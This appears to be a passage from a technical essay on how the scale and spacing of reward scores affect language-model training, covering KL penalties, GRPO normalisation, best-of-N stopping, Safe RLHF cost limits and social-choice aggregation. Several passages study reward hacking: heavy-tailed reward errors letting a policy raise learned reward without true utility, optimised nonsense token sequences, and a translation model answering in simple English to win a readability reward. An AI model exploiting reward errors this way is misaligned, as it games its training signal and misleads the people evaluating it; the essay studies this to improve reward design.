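Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as x grows, while the gain in average reward remains. Since c can be any number, the average reward can rise without limit with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

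Let the learned reward be V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can have a much higher average learned reward but almost the same average V. For example, if V is standard normal, a divergence of 0.0003 can change average V by at most about 0.02, while the average learned reward can rise by 15 or 15,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

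By contrast, they also prove that the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error X has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest rewards come almost entirely from replies inside that band, so selecting for ever higher rewards can't push the average true utility above 1.

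The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also gave little sign of heavy tails. They scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that using it one time in a hundred would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues suspect that when optimisation harms the true utility in practice, the usual cause is dependence between errors and true utility.

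A heavy tail depends on how the scores are spaced, not on their order. Replacing each score s in the example with s/(1 + s) keeps every ranking and puts all scores below 1. Giving replies with original scores above a million one time in 100,000 then adds less than 0.00001 to the average. The transformation has to be applied to each reply's score before averaging, because if it is applied to the average, a policy can still get close to the maximum with a few extreme replies.

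The reverse change creates a heavy tail. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves every ranking. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed reward with a KL penalty and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the training reward generally kept rising, but the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed.

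The collapse did not occur when they replaced the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare reply common much more heavily. In the example with a tail of 1/x³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 with the line at 1,000 and 18.4 with the line at a million, so the penalty rises rather than falls further into the tail. They found the same contrast without any artificial stretching when they trained a policy to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores highly. That attack gave the reward model only the reply, not the prompt, a setting unusually favourable to such exploits.

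Bounding the reward causes a different problem if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Profits can take extreme values, and an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation of a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, rescales the scores on every prompt. It draws a group of G replies and replaces each score by

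A = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantage GRPO computes for each reply doesn't change if one adds a constant to the scores or multiplies them by a positive number, even if these numbers differ from prompt to prompt. In a group of two, the higher-scoring reply gets 1 and the other gets −1, so a distortion that preserves the order of the scores has no effect.

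In larger groups, the advantages depend on the spacing of the rewards. If a group consists of A, B and C, their advantages are −1.30, 0.16 and 1.14 under the true rewards, and −1.10, −0.23 and 1.32 under the squared ones. Because the advantage of B, the decent reply, changes sign, training on this group raises B's probability under the true rewards and lowers it under the squared ones.

| Training method | Own constant for each prompt | One multiplier for all prompts | Own multiplier for each prompt | Other monotone distortions |
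|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with fixed β | Safe | Unsafe unless β changes too | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Limit on the average KL divergence | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Limit on the KL divergence for each prompt | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| GRPO, groups of two | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the influence of outliers. In a group of G responses, no score's advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 when G is eight. Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, so if they kept the usual division, unbounded rewards alone can't explain the collapse they observed. The altered spacing of scores within groups probably contributed.

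In exchange, GRPO loses all information about how much is at stake on a prompt. The loss is severe because of how GRPO computes its penalty, which Vojnovic and Yun show acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Where training settles, the policy satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of reply y under the new policy itself. Every reply's average advantage must therefore stay below β. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the groups are large. The right answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is its probability, so p must exceed 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, a common default, that is 99.8 per cent, whether the right answer is worth 1 point more than the wrong one or 0.001. Under the exponential formula with the same β, a difference of 0.001 would multiply the odds by only 1.03.

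Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Let p now be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so for large groups GRPO maximises the average of that function instead of the average success rate.

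The function is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the optimal policy when there is only one prompt, or when a policy can succeed every time on every prompt. Otherwise it can, because it distorts each prompt's success rate before training averages them. A policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on each of two prompts has a higher average success rate than one that succeeds 100 per cent of the time on one and 15 per cent on the other. But GRPO's objective is higher for the second policy, at 1.97 compared with 1.77. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such function to the plain success rate.

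With very large groups, a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate. Real groups are small, and a group in which all replies are right or all are wrong has no effect on the reward part of the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms that the KL penalty dominates the update on such prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact effect for any group size. From their figures for groups of eight, the ratio in this example is only about 1.3. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, they calculate that with large groups the division raises the contribution of very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent of the gradient, but that 44 per cent of groups of eight would contribute nothing.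 *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the scaling factor in training runs with groups of eight and found it 17 per cent larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones.

When rewards depend on more than correctness, the division can have effects beyond reweighting. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the reward included a bonus for diverse answers, and the division shifted the balance between two answers by up to 0.19. The size of the shift did not rise or fall steadily with group size.

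*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) considers dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts instead. This keeps the differences in stakes between prompts, but multiplying the reward by a separate factor for each prompt is then no longer harmless. Developers can also leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, but then the scale of the reward relative to β matters again. In a small test on school mathematics problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO, which also drops a correction for length, reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent accuracy in two runs, against 52.6 per cent for a standard run. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs, and every variant was still changing after 80 steps.

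## Weighing reward against cost, length, time or a second goal

Developers subtract many things from a reward besides the KL penalty, because long replies take time to read, sampling extra replies uses computing power, and a more helpful reply may also be more dangerous. When a reward is weighed against another quantity, its scale determines how many tokens, seconds or points of safety are worth giving up for one more point of reward.

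Suppose the decent reply B costs 0.1 to produce and the excellent reply C costs 0.6, because C is much longer. With true rewards of 0.6 and 1, B is worth 0.5 after costs and C only 0.4, so B is the better choice. If a reward model doubles every score, B is worth 1.1 after costs and C 1.4, so the system picks C. Any multiplier above 1.25 has this effect. If the reward model instead adds 3 to every score, B is worth 3.5 and C 3.4, so the system still picks B.

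A shift is the only change that is harmless for all possible costs. Suppose a distortion changes the gap in reward between two replies from g to g′. If the higher-scoring reply costs more than the other by an amount between g and g′, the two rewards lead to different choices. A safe distortion must therefore leave every gap as it is, so it can only add a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. (Even a shift can do harm if the system may decline to reply at no cost, because lowering every score can make silence the best option.)

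The unit of Bradley-Terry scores depends on how consistent the annotators are, which is awkward when the scores are weighed against something else, such as length. If more careful annotators prefer one reply to another 88 per cent of the time instead of 73, the score gap between the two replies doubles. A length penalty tuned to the old reward model then has half as much effect relative to that gap, although nobody has changed their mind about which reply is better or by how much.

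### When to stop drawing replies

When each draw in best-of-N has a cost, the system has to decide when to stop. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, in which a player opens boxes at a cost and keeps the best prize found. Martin Weitzman published the optimal strategy in 1978. When all the boxes are alike, the player should stop once the expected improvement on the best prize so far from opening another box is no greater than the cost of opening it.

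Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02. If the best reward so far is b, another draw improves on it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. This equals the penalty at b = 0.8, so the system stops once a reward exceeds 0.8. One draw in five does, so the system stops after 5 draws on average.

If the learned reward is twice the true one, the expected gain doubles to (1 − b)² while the cost stays at 0.02. The system then keeps drawing until it finds a true reward of at least about 0.86, which takes about 7 draws.

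| Learned reward | True reward at which the system stops | Average number of draws | Average true reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.80 | 5 | 0.800 |
| True reward plus 3 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.800 |
| Twice the true reward | 0.86 | 7.1 | 0.788 |
| Square of the true reward | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.791 |
| 100 times the true reward | 0.98 | 50 | −0.010 |

Doubling the reward loses only 0.012, because near the best stopping point the extra reward nearly makes up for the extra draws, but a hundredfold error loses everything. Squaring the reward has nearly the same effect as doubling it, because the square rises about twice as fast as the true reward near the top of the scale, where the agent decides whether to stop.

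Kalayci and colleagues deal with the unit by turning each score into an estimated probability that the user accepts the reply. A reply with score v has the acceptance rate

2 / (1 + exp(κ − v)),

capped at 1, where κ is the score at the 99th percentile for that prompt. A reply one point below this benchmark has an acceptance rate of 54 per cent. After that, the stopping rule depends only on the cost of a draw divided by the value of an accepted reply, which a business might be able to estimate. But the conversion relies on the reward model's unit being right. If the model doubled all its scores, the same reply would be two points below the benchmark and its acceptance rate would be 24 per cent.

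They tested ratios from 0.002 to 0.0002, which make an accepted reply worth between 500 and 5,000 draws. Over 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, their rule nearly always achieved a higher net reward, after a deduction for each draw, than the best fixed N. They calculated net reward from the same scores that guided the stopping, so the test could not have detected a wrong unit. For users who can't say how much reward a draw is worth, they offer a version that stops at a chosen acceptance rate.

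### A bonus for every step

For an agent that acts many times, a constant error in the reward for each step changes how much the agent gains or loses by taking longer. Suppose one path earns a total of 1 in two steps and another earns 0.8 in five. A reward model that adds 0.2 to every step scores them at 1.4 and 1.8, so the worse path gets the higher score. Any bonus above about 0.07 per step would reverse the choice. If both paths took five steps, each would gain the same amount and the better one would still score higher.

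As in the earlier grid worlds, comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal such a bonus. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an extreme case in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If the true reward is −1 for every step before the goal, a learned reward of +1 per step fits the comparisons equally well, but an agent trained on it learns never to reach the goal.

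Comparisons between finished paths of different lengths would expose the error. If annotators judge by total reward with logistic noise, they should choose the two-step path over the five-step one 55 per cent of the time, whereas the reward with the bonus predicts 40 per cent. The earlier remedy of letting segments run on past the end of the task would also expose it. Knox and colleagues found that rewards learned without this remedy, on the assumption that people judge by total reward, performed catastrophically in grid worlds that can end early, with both real human preferences and artificial ones. They suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length.

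### Discounting

A discount factor is another way to account for time, by making later rewards worth less. Suppose an agent can have a single reward of 0.6 now or a single reward of 1 three steps later. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 0.73 and the agent should wait, while with γ = 0.8 it is worth 0.51 and the agent should not. Doubling both rewards changes neither choice, but adding 1 to both makes the immediate reward better even at γ = 0.9, by 1.6 to 1.46. Because shifting a single discounted reward can change the optimal choice and rescaling it doesn't, the reward has to be on a ratio scale, in Stevens's terms. With a fixed penalty per step instead of discounting, rescaling that reward can change the choice, but shifting it doesn't.

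Preference data often can't determine the discount factor γ. Annotators for most chat models compare single steps. Knox and colleagues point out that every discount factor then predicts the same choices, because the first reward is never discounted. The developer therefore has to choose γ, and the choice can change the optimal policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer rewards from what people do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild mistakes about how behaviour depends on reward can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In their longer treatment, they prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe for any model of behaviour that leaves potential-based shaping undetermined.

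This happens because shaping for one discount factor doesn't cancel under another, as in the earlier detour example. If the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9 and the person's true factor is 0.899, each move into a state with potential Φ leaves a remainder of 0.001 × Φ. If Φ is 10,000, that is an unwanted reward of 10. The theorem depends on very large potentials. If potentials are modest, a small error in γ leaves only a small error in the reward, although it may still reverse choices between options of nearly equal value.

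People may not have a constant discount factor at all. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

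−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is now better. Only exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ, rules out such reversals in every case.

The same reward can therefore produce three kinds of behaviour. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, a naïve one buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one foresees the change of mind and never buys it. An observer who doesn't know which kind of person they are watching may misread the reward completely.

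Even when the kind of person is known, their behaviour may not determine the best policy for an exponentially discounting agent trained on the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes always end, some other reward explains the person's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies for the agent. The only exception is when the person and the agent give the next step the same weight relative to the present. With k = 1 the person gives it a weight of one half, so even unlimited observation of this person does not determine the best policy for an agent with γ = 0.99. The theorem doesn't cover how often a learning algorithm would learn one of the wrong rewards.

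### Adding several rewards

A developer with separate reward models for different goals most commonly takes a weighted sum of their scores. The reply with the highest sum stays the same if a constant is added to each reward, even a different constant for each, or if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. Multiplying the rewards by different numbers changes their relative weights, which can change the best reply. This problem arises in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines rubric scores of 0 or 1 with a reward model's continuous scores.

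GRPO doesn't solve this, because it rescales the scores only after adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly follows the second reward, even if it is unimportant.

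A small Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model earned a readability score of 0.99 by answering in simple English. Standardising each reward within the group before adding them raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting translations to those of the original model in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for translations from ordinary GRPO.

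After this change, multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it has no effect. But the standard deviations determine the relative weight of the two rewards. If the replies to a prompt are almost equally safe but differ greatly in usefulness, a trivial difference in safety counts as much as a large difference in usefulness. *Quark Medical Alignment* also standardises each reward, but with statistics that stay fixed throughout training, so the relative weight does not change with the policy.

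Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give another reason to rescale each reward before adding them together. Suppose a group has two replies and one meets no goals. Ordinary GRPO gives the other reply the same advantage whether it meets one goal or two, while separate rescaling gives it twice the advantage for meeting two. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, separate rescaling raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent.

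The size of a weight can also be a misleading guide to its effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a short answer earns w. At w = 1 a short wrong answer ties with a long right one, and above that it scores higher. If only right answers can earn the bonus for brevity, every positive w ranks short right answers first, long right ones second and wrong ones last. The size of w still matters when training averages over replies, but it can no longer make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Liu and colleagues found that, without this condition, halving the weight on a length limit barely changed how often replies exceeded it.

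### Requiring a reply to be good in every respect

A weighted sum lets excellence in one respect make up for failure in another. Wang and colleagues wanted a sum that rewards replies for being good in all respects at once. Their log-sigmoid transformation turns each reward into the logarithm of the probability that the reply beats a reference reply. If the judgements are independent, the probability that a reply is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum

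log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂) + …

In their example, one reply has a probability of 0.9 of being good in each of two respects, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Raw Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The two replies get the same total, because 9 × 9 = 81 and (0.45/0.55) × (0.99/0.01) = 81. Adding log-probabilities instead multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first reply and about 0.45 for the second. With this second sum as the reward and β = 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the factor is nearly 400.

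The rule has an exchange rate too, but it varies with the reply. Raising one raw reward by a point adds approximately 1 minus the probability that the reply is already good in that respect. For the unbalanced reply, a small improvement in its weak respect therefore adds 55 times as much as an equal improvement in its strong one. The choice of reference reply takes the place of a weight. If the reference scores low on one goal, it is easy to beat there, and training soon turns to the other goal. Adding a constant to either reward has no effect, because the reference score rises by the same amount, but multiplying a reward changes the probabilities. Doubling the scores, for example, turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.99.

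The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and reply, whether someone finds the reply helpful is unrelated to whether they find it harmless. This is doubtful for instructions on picking a lock, where the same detail may lead a judge to call the reply both helpful and harmful. The assumption hardly matters in the numerical example, because the balanced reply is good in both respects at least 80 per cent of the time and the other reply at most 45 per cent, whatever the dependence. But if the probabilities of being found helpful and of being found harmless are both 0.5, the probability of both together could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the rule always gives 0.25.

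Wang and colleagues tested the rule on helpfulness and harmlessness against the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. They counted a reply as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median in both respects. The rule won more often at every KL divergence, and it also did better in best-of-N, with N up to 191. A monotone distortion such as the log-sigmoid can't change which reply best-of-N picks when there is only one reward, but it can when applied to each of two rewards before adding them, because the log-sigmoid breaks ties like the one above and reverses some close choices. The definition of a win favoured the new rule because it required success in both respects. Someone willing to give up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness might have preferred the weighted sum.

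### Fixed weights and hard limits

Instead of putting a price on harm, a developer can limit it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximise average reward subject to a limit on cost. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), where d is the limit on average cost, training works with the average of

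reward − λ × (cost − d).

The multiplier λ, which weights cost against reward, rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If all the reward model's scores double, λ ends up twice as high and the optimal policy stays the same. Likewise, if the stopping example had an average budget of 5 draws per prompt instead of a penalty per draw, doubling the reward would leave the stopping point at 0.8.

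A limit on cost depends on where zero lies, however, and comparisons alone don't determine that. Adding 2 to every cost would fit the annotators' comparisons equally well but could put every reply over the limit. Dai and colleagues therefore also ask annotators whether each reply is safe, and train the cost model to give unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative ones. The cost model put about 96 per cent of replies on the correct side of zero in the first round of training and about 85 per cent in the next two.

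Keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero is hard to enforce in training, so the limit applies to the average cost instead. Whether a policy meets this limit depends on how far apart the costs are. Suppose a safe reply costs −1 and a very harmful one costs 9. A policy that gives the harmful reply 10 per cent of the time has an average cost of zero, which meets the limit. If the cost model compresses the 9 to 4, the policy can give the harmful reply 20 per cent of the time and still meet the limit, even though both costs have kept their sign and order.

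The table assumes that the system must always reply, that it can choose freely on each prompt, and that there is no KL penalty.

| Change | Fixed weight on cost | Limit on average cost | Limit on the cost of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to the reward | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Multiply the reward by a positive number | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Any other monotone distortion of the reward | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
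| Add a constant to the cost | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Multiply the cost by a positive number | Unsafe | Safe if the limit is zero | Safe if the limit is zero |
| Any other increasing change of the cost that leaves the limit in place | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

With a KL penalty, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), multiplying the reward is unsafe in every column unless β changes too. The same paper describes later methods that replace the limit on average cost. One constrains the whole distribution of costs. In its simplest form, such a constraint requires that the policy exceed any given cost no more often than some benchmark does, and applying the same increasing function to all the costs can't affect whether the policy meets it. Another method addresses a weakness that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety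 Constraints* (2025) points out, which is that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit.

Dai and colleagues compared a weight on cost, λ, that adjusts during training with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, starting from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Very low and very high fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusting weight, as judged by GPT-4 on both goals. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ has the same optimal policy, provided that the policy is unrestricted and training includes a KL penalty. The advantage must therefore come from finding a suitable weight or from changing it during training. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent, but the limit on cost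 can't account for the whole drop, because they also collected new preference data in each round and added prompts from deliberate attacks in the last two.

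## Combining the preferences of many users

A reward model usually learns from many people but gives each reply only one score. Suppose three users compare two replies, A and B. The first user values A at 1 and B at 0, while the other two each value A at 0 and B at 0.4. If the score is the sum of these values, A scores higher, with 1 against 0.8. Halving the first user's values lowers A's score to 0.5, so B now scores higher. Yet halving is a positive affine change, so it affects neither the first user's ranking nor their choices between gambles. A distortion that is harmless for every user separately can therefore change the best reply for the group.

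### What can be compared between users

Adding up the values assumes that a gap of 1 means the same for every user. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed how to state such assumptions exactly, by specifying which changes to the users' numbers lose no information and requiring the group's ranking to stay the same under all of them. These are invariance classes again, but each change now applies to all the users' scales at once. The table draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and on Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004). All multipliers in it are positive.

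| What the numbers can tell us | Changes that lose no information | Main rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's order | A different increasing function for each user | Dictatorship |
| Each user's order and gaps | A different multiplier and constant for each user | Dictatorship |
| Who is better off than whom | The same increasing function for everyone | Favour the worst off |
| Who gains more than whom | The same multiplier for everyone, a different constant for each | Highest sum |
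| Both of these | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | Highest sum, favour the worst off |

The first row is the setting of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow required that the group prefer one option to another if everybody does. He also required that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that nobody be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. He proved that no rule meets all these conditions if there are three or more options.

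Utilities derived from choices between gambles also show how far apart the options are on each user's own scale, but Sen proved that this extra information doesn't help, and Blackorby and Bossert give a short argument. When a group compares two options, each user contributes only two numbers, and any increasing function changes two numbers in the same way as multiplying by some positive number and adding a constant. For example, a function that turns 0 into 3 and 1 into 10 has the same effect as multiplying by 7 and adding 3. A rule that ignores each user's own multiplier and constant can therefore use only the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

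The impossibility no longer holds if we can make comparisons between users. If we can compare levels, we can judge an option by its worst-off user. Leximin refines this rule by breaking ties using the second worst-off user, then the third, and so on. In the opening example, the worst-off user gets 0 from either reply, and the second worst-off gets 0 from A and 0.4 from B, so leximin picks B.

Different distortions change the choices made by the sum and leximin. If we take the square root of everyone's values, leximin still picks B, but the sum switches from A to B, by 1.26 to 1. If we instead subtract 1 from both of the first user's values, the sum still picks A, by 0 to −0.2, but leximin switches from B to A because B would leave the first user at −1.

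d’Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared sets of conditions that differ mainly in the information available to the planner. Later work found that few reasonable rules remain even if both levels and gaps are comparable. Suppose a rule treats at least three users alike, welcomes any gain that costs nobody anything, ignores users who are unaffected by a choice, and does not always side with the better off. Then it must be leximin or agree with the sum whenever the sums differ. Roberts (2006) regards this as a limitation, because the rules must ignore a range of facts about how welfare is distributed.

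Rules between these two need even more information. Summing the square roots of users' welfare gives extra weight to the badly off, but it requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Another rule sums −exp(−γ × utility) over all users, where a larger γ gives more weight to the badly off. This is exponential utility with users in place of outcomes, so adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking, but changing the unit can.

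A developer might rescale each user's values to run from 0 to 1, so that a separate multiplier and constant for each user no longer affect the result. But this assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone. With only two options, the method always amounts to a majority vote, so B wins the opening example by 2 to 1. Asking users for grades instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an A from a strict grader may mean more than an A from a lenient one.

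### Harsanyi's theorem and the question of welfare

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used preferences between lotteries to argue for summing utilities. He showed that if every user's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every user is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities, plus a constant.

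The argument uses the list of expected utilities, one per user, that each lottery offers. Two lotteries with the same list leave every user indifferent, so the group's utility can depend only on the list. An even chance of two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs, and the group's utility for it must also be halfway between its utilities for the two. The same holds for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. The weights are positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some user does and no user disagrees. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because Harsanyi considers one fixed set of preferences, while Arrow's conditions also link the group's rankings across different sets.

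The theorem does not determine the weights. In the opening example, A is optimal under equal weights. If the first user's scale is halved, B is optimal under equal weights, but A is optimal again if the first user has a weight of 2. Both sets of weights satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions.

Sen and later the economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that the utilities in the theorem need not measure welfare. They may partly reflect a person's attitude to risk, as in the earlier coffee example. Suppose two users are cautious, and the utility that describes each user's choices is the square root of that user's welfare. The first reply gives each user a welfare of 0.36, and the second gives one user 1 and the other 0. The second reply has the higher total welfare (1 against 0.72), but the first has the higher total utility (1.2 against 1). Harsanyi's sum then adds up square roots of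 welfare instead of welfare itself, so calling it utilitarian is a mistake.

Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. The philosopher John Broome argued that amounts of welfare have no settled meaning until we say how to weigh them against each other, and that weighing them under uncertainty is a natural way to give them one. A developer can also leave welfare aside, because anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to rank policies by some weighted sum of the utilities, whatever they measure. The objection then applies only to the claim that a particular set of weights is fair.

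In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) argue that a planner is justified in treating users' utilities as comparable only if the utilities share a unit, meaning something that can be added to any situation and raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Suppose each minute cut from the wait raises every user's utility by 1, whatever the reply. The first user in the opening example would then wait up to a minute longer to get A instead of B, and each of the others would wait up to 0.4 minutes longer to get B instead of A. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who makes only the comparisons that a common unit justifies, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must use the sum of users' utilities.

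However, there may be several common units. If the first user would pay 50 cents to save a minute and each of the others would pay a dollar, then A is worth 50 cents to the first user and B is worth 40 cents to each of the others. A has the higher total when benefits are measured in minutes, but B has the higher total when they are measured in money. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires a further economic or moral judgement.

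For users who maximise expected utility and whose preferences are varied enough, the requirement still leaves essentially only two kinds of comparable utility, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their normalised logarithms. Harsanyi's sum, the sum after rescaling each user's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and a rule that multiplies users' gains all use one of these. This supports Harsanyi's use of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities over alternatives such as their squares. It doesn't fully answer Sen and Weymark, because Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel.

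### One reward for a mixed population

Most reward models never receive anybody's utilities. Developers fit one Bradley-Terry score for each reply to everyone's comparisons, as if a single person had made them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random user prefers the reply to another random reply. (The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda advocated in the 18th century.)

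Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in the score of reply y can't reduce the training loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of P(y preferred to z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages are over random replies z to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function. The left-hand side is the Borda count of y. The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

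In the following example, five users choose between three replies, P, Q and R, and always pick the one they value more.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of three users | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value to each of the other two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

P has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each other option. But everyone prefers Q to R, which lifts Q's Borda count above P's. The fitted scores imply that 58 per cent of users prefer Q to P, although 60 per cent prefer P.

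Here the Borda count uses only users' rankings, so applying an increasing transformation to any user's scale doesn't affect it. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without R, the fitted score of P would be 0.41 higher than that of Q. With R, Q comes first whenever R makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies. A language model may produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the top reply can depend on how often the model repeats R. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure nearness. Users can also exploit this dependence on R by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like P falsely said that they preferred R to Q, P would come first.

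Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reply's Borda count is the average, over users, of its percentile in each user's own ranking. The Borda count is therefore the average of each user's calibrated reward from best-of-N. This average depends on how far apart each user's scores are, but percentiles don't measure how strongly a user prefers one reply to another.

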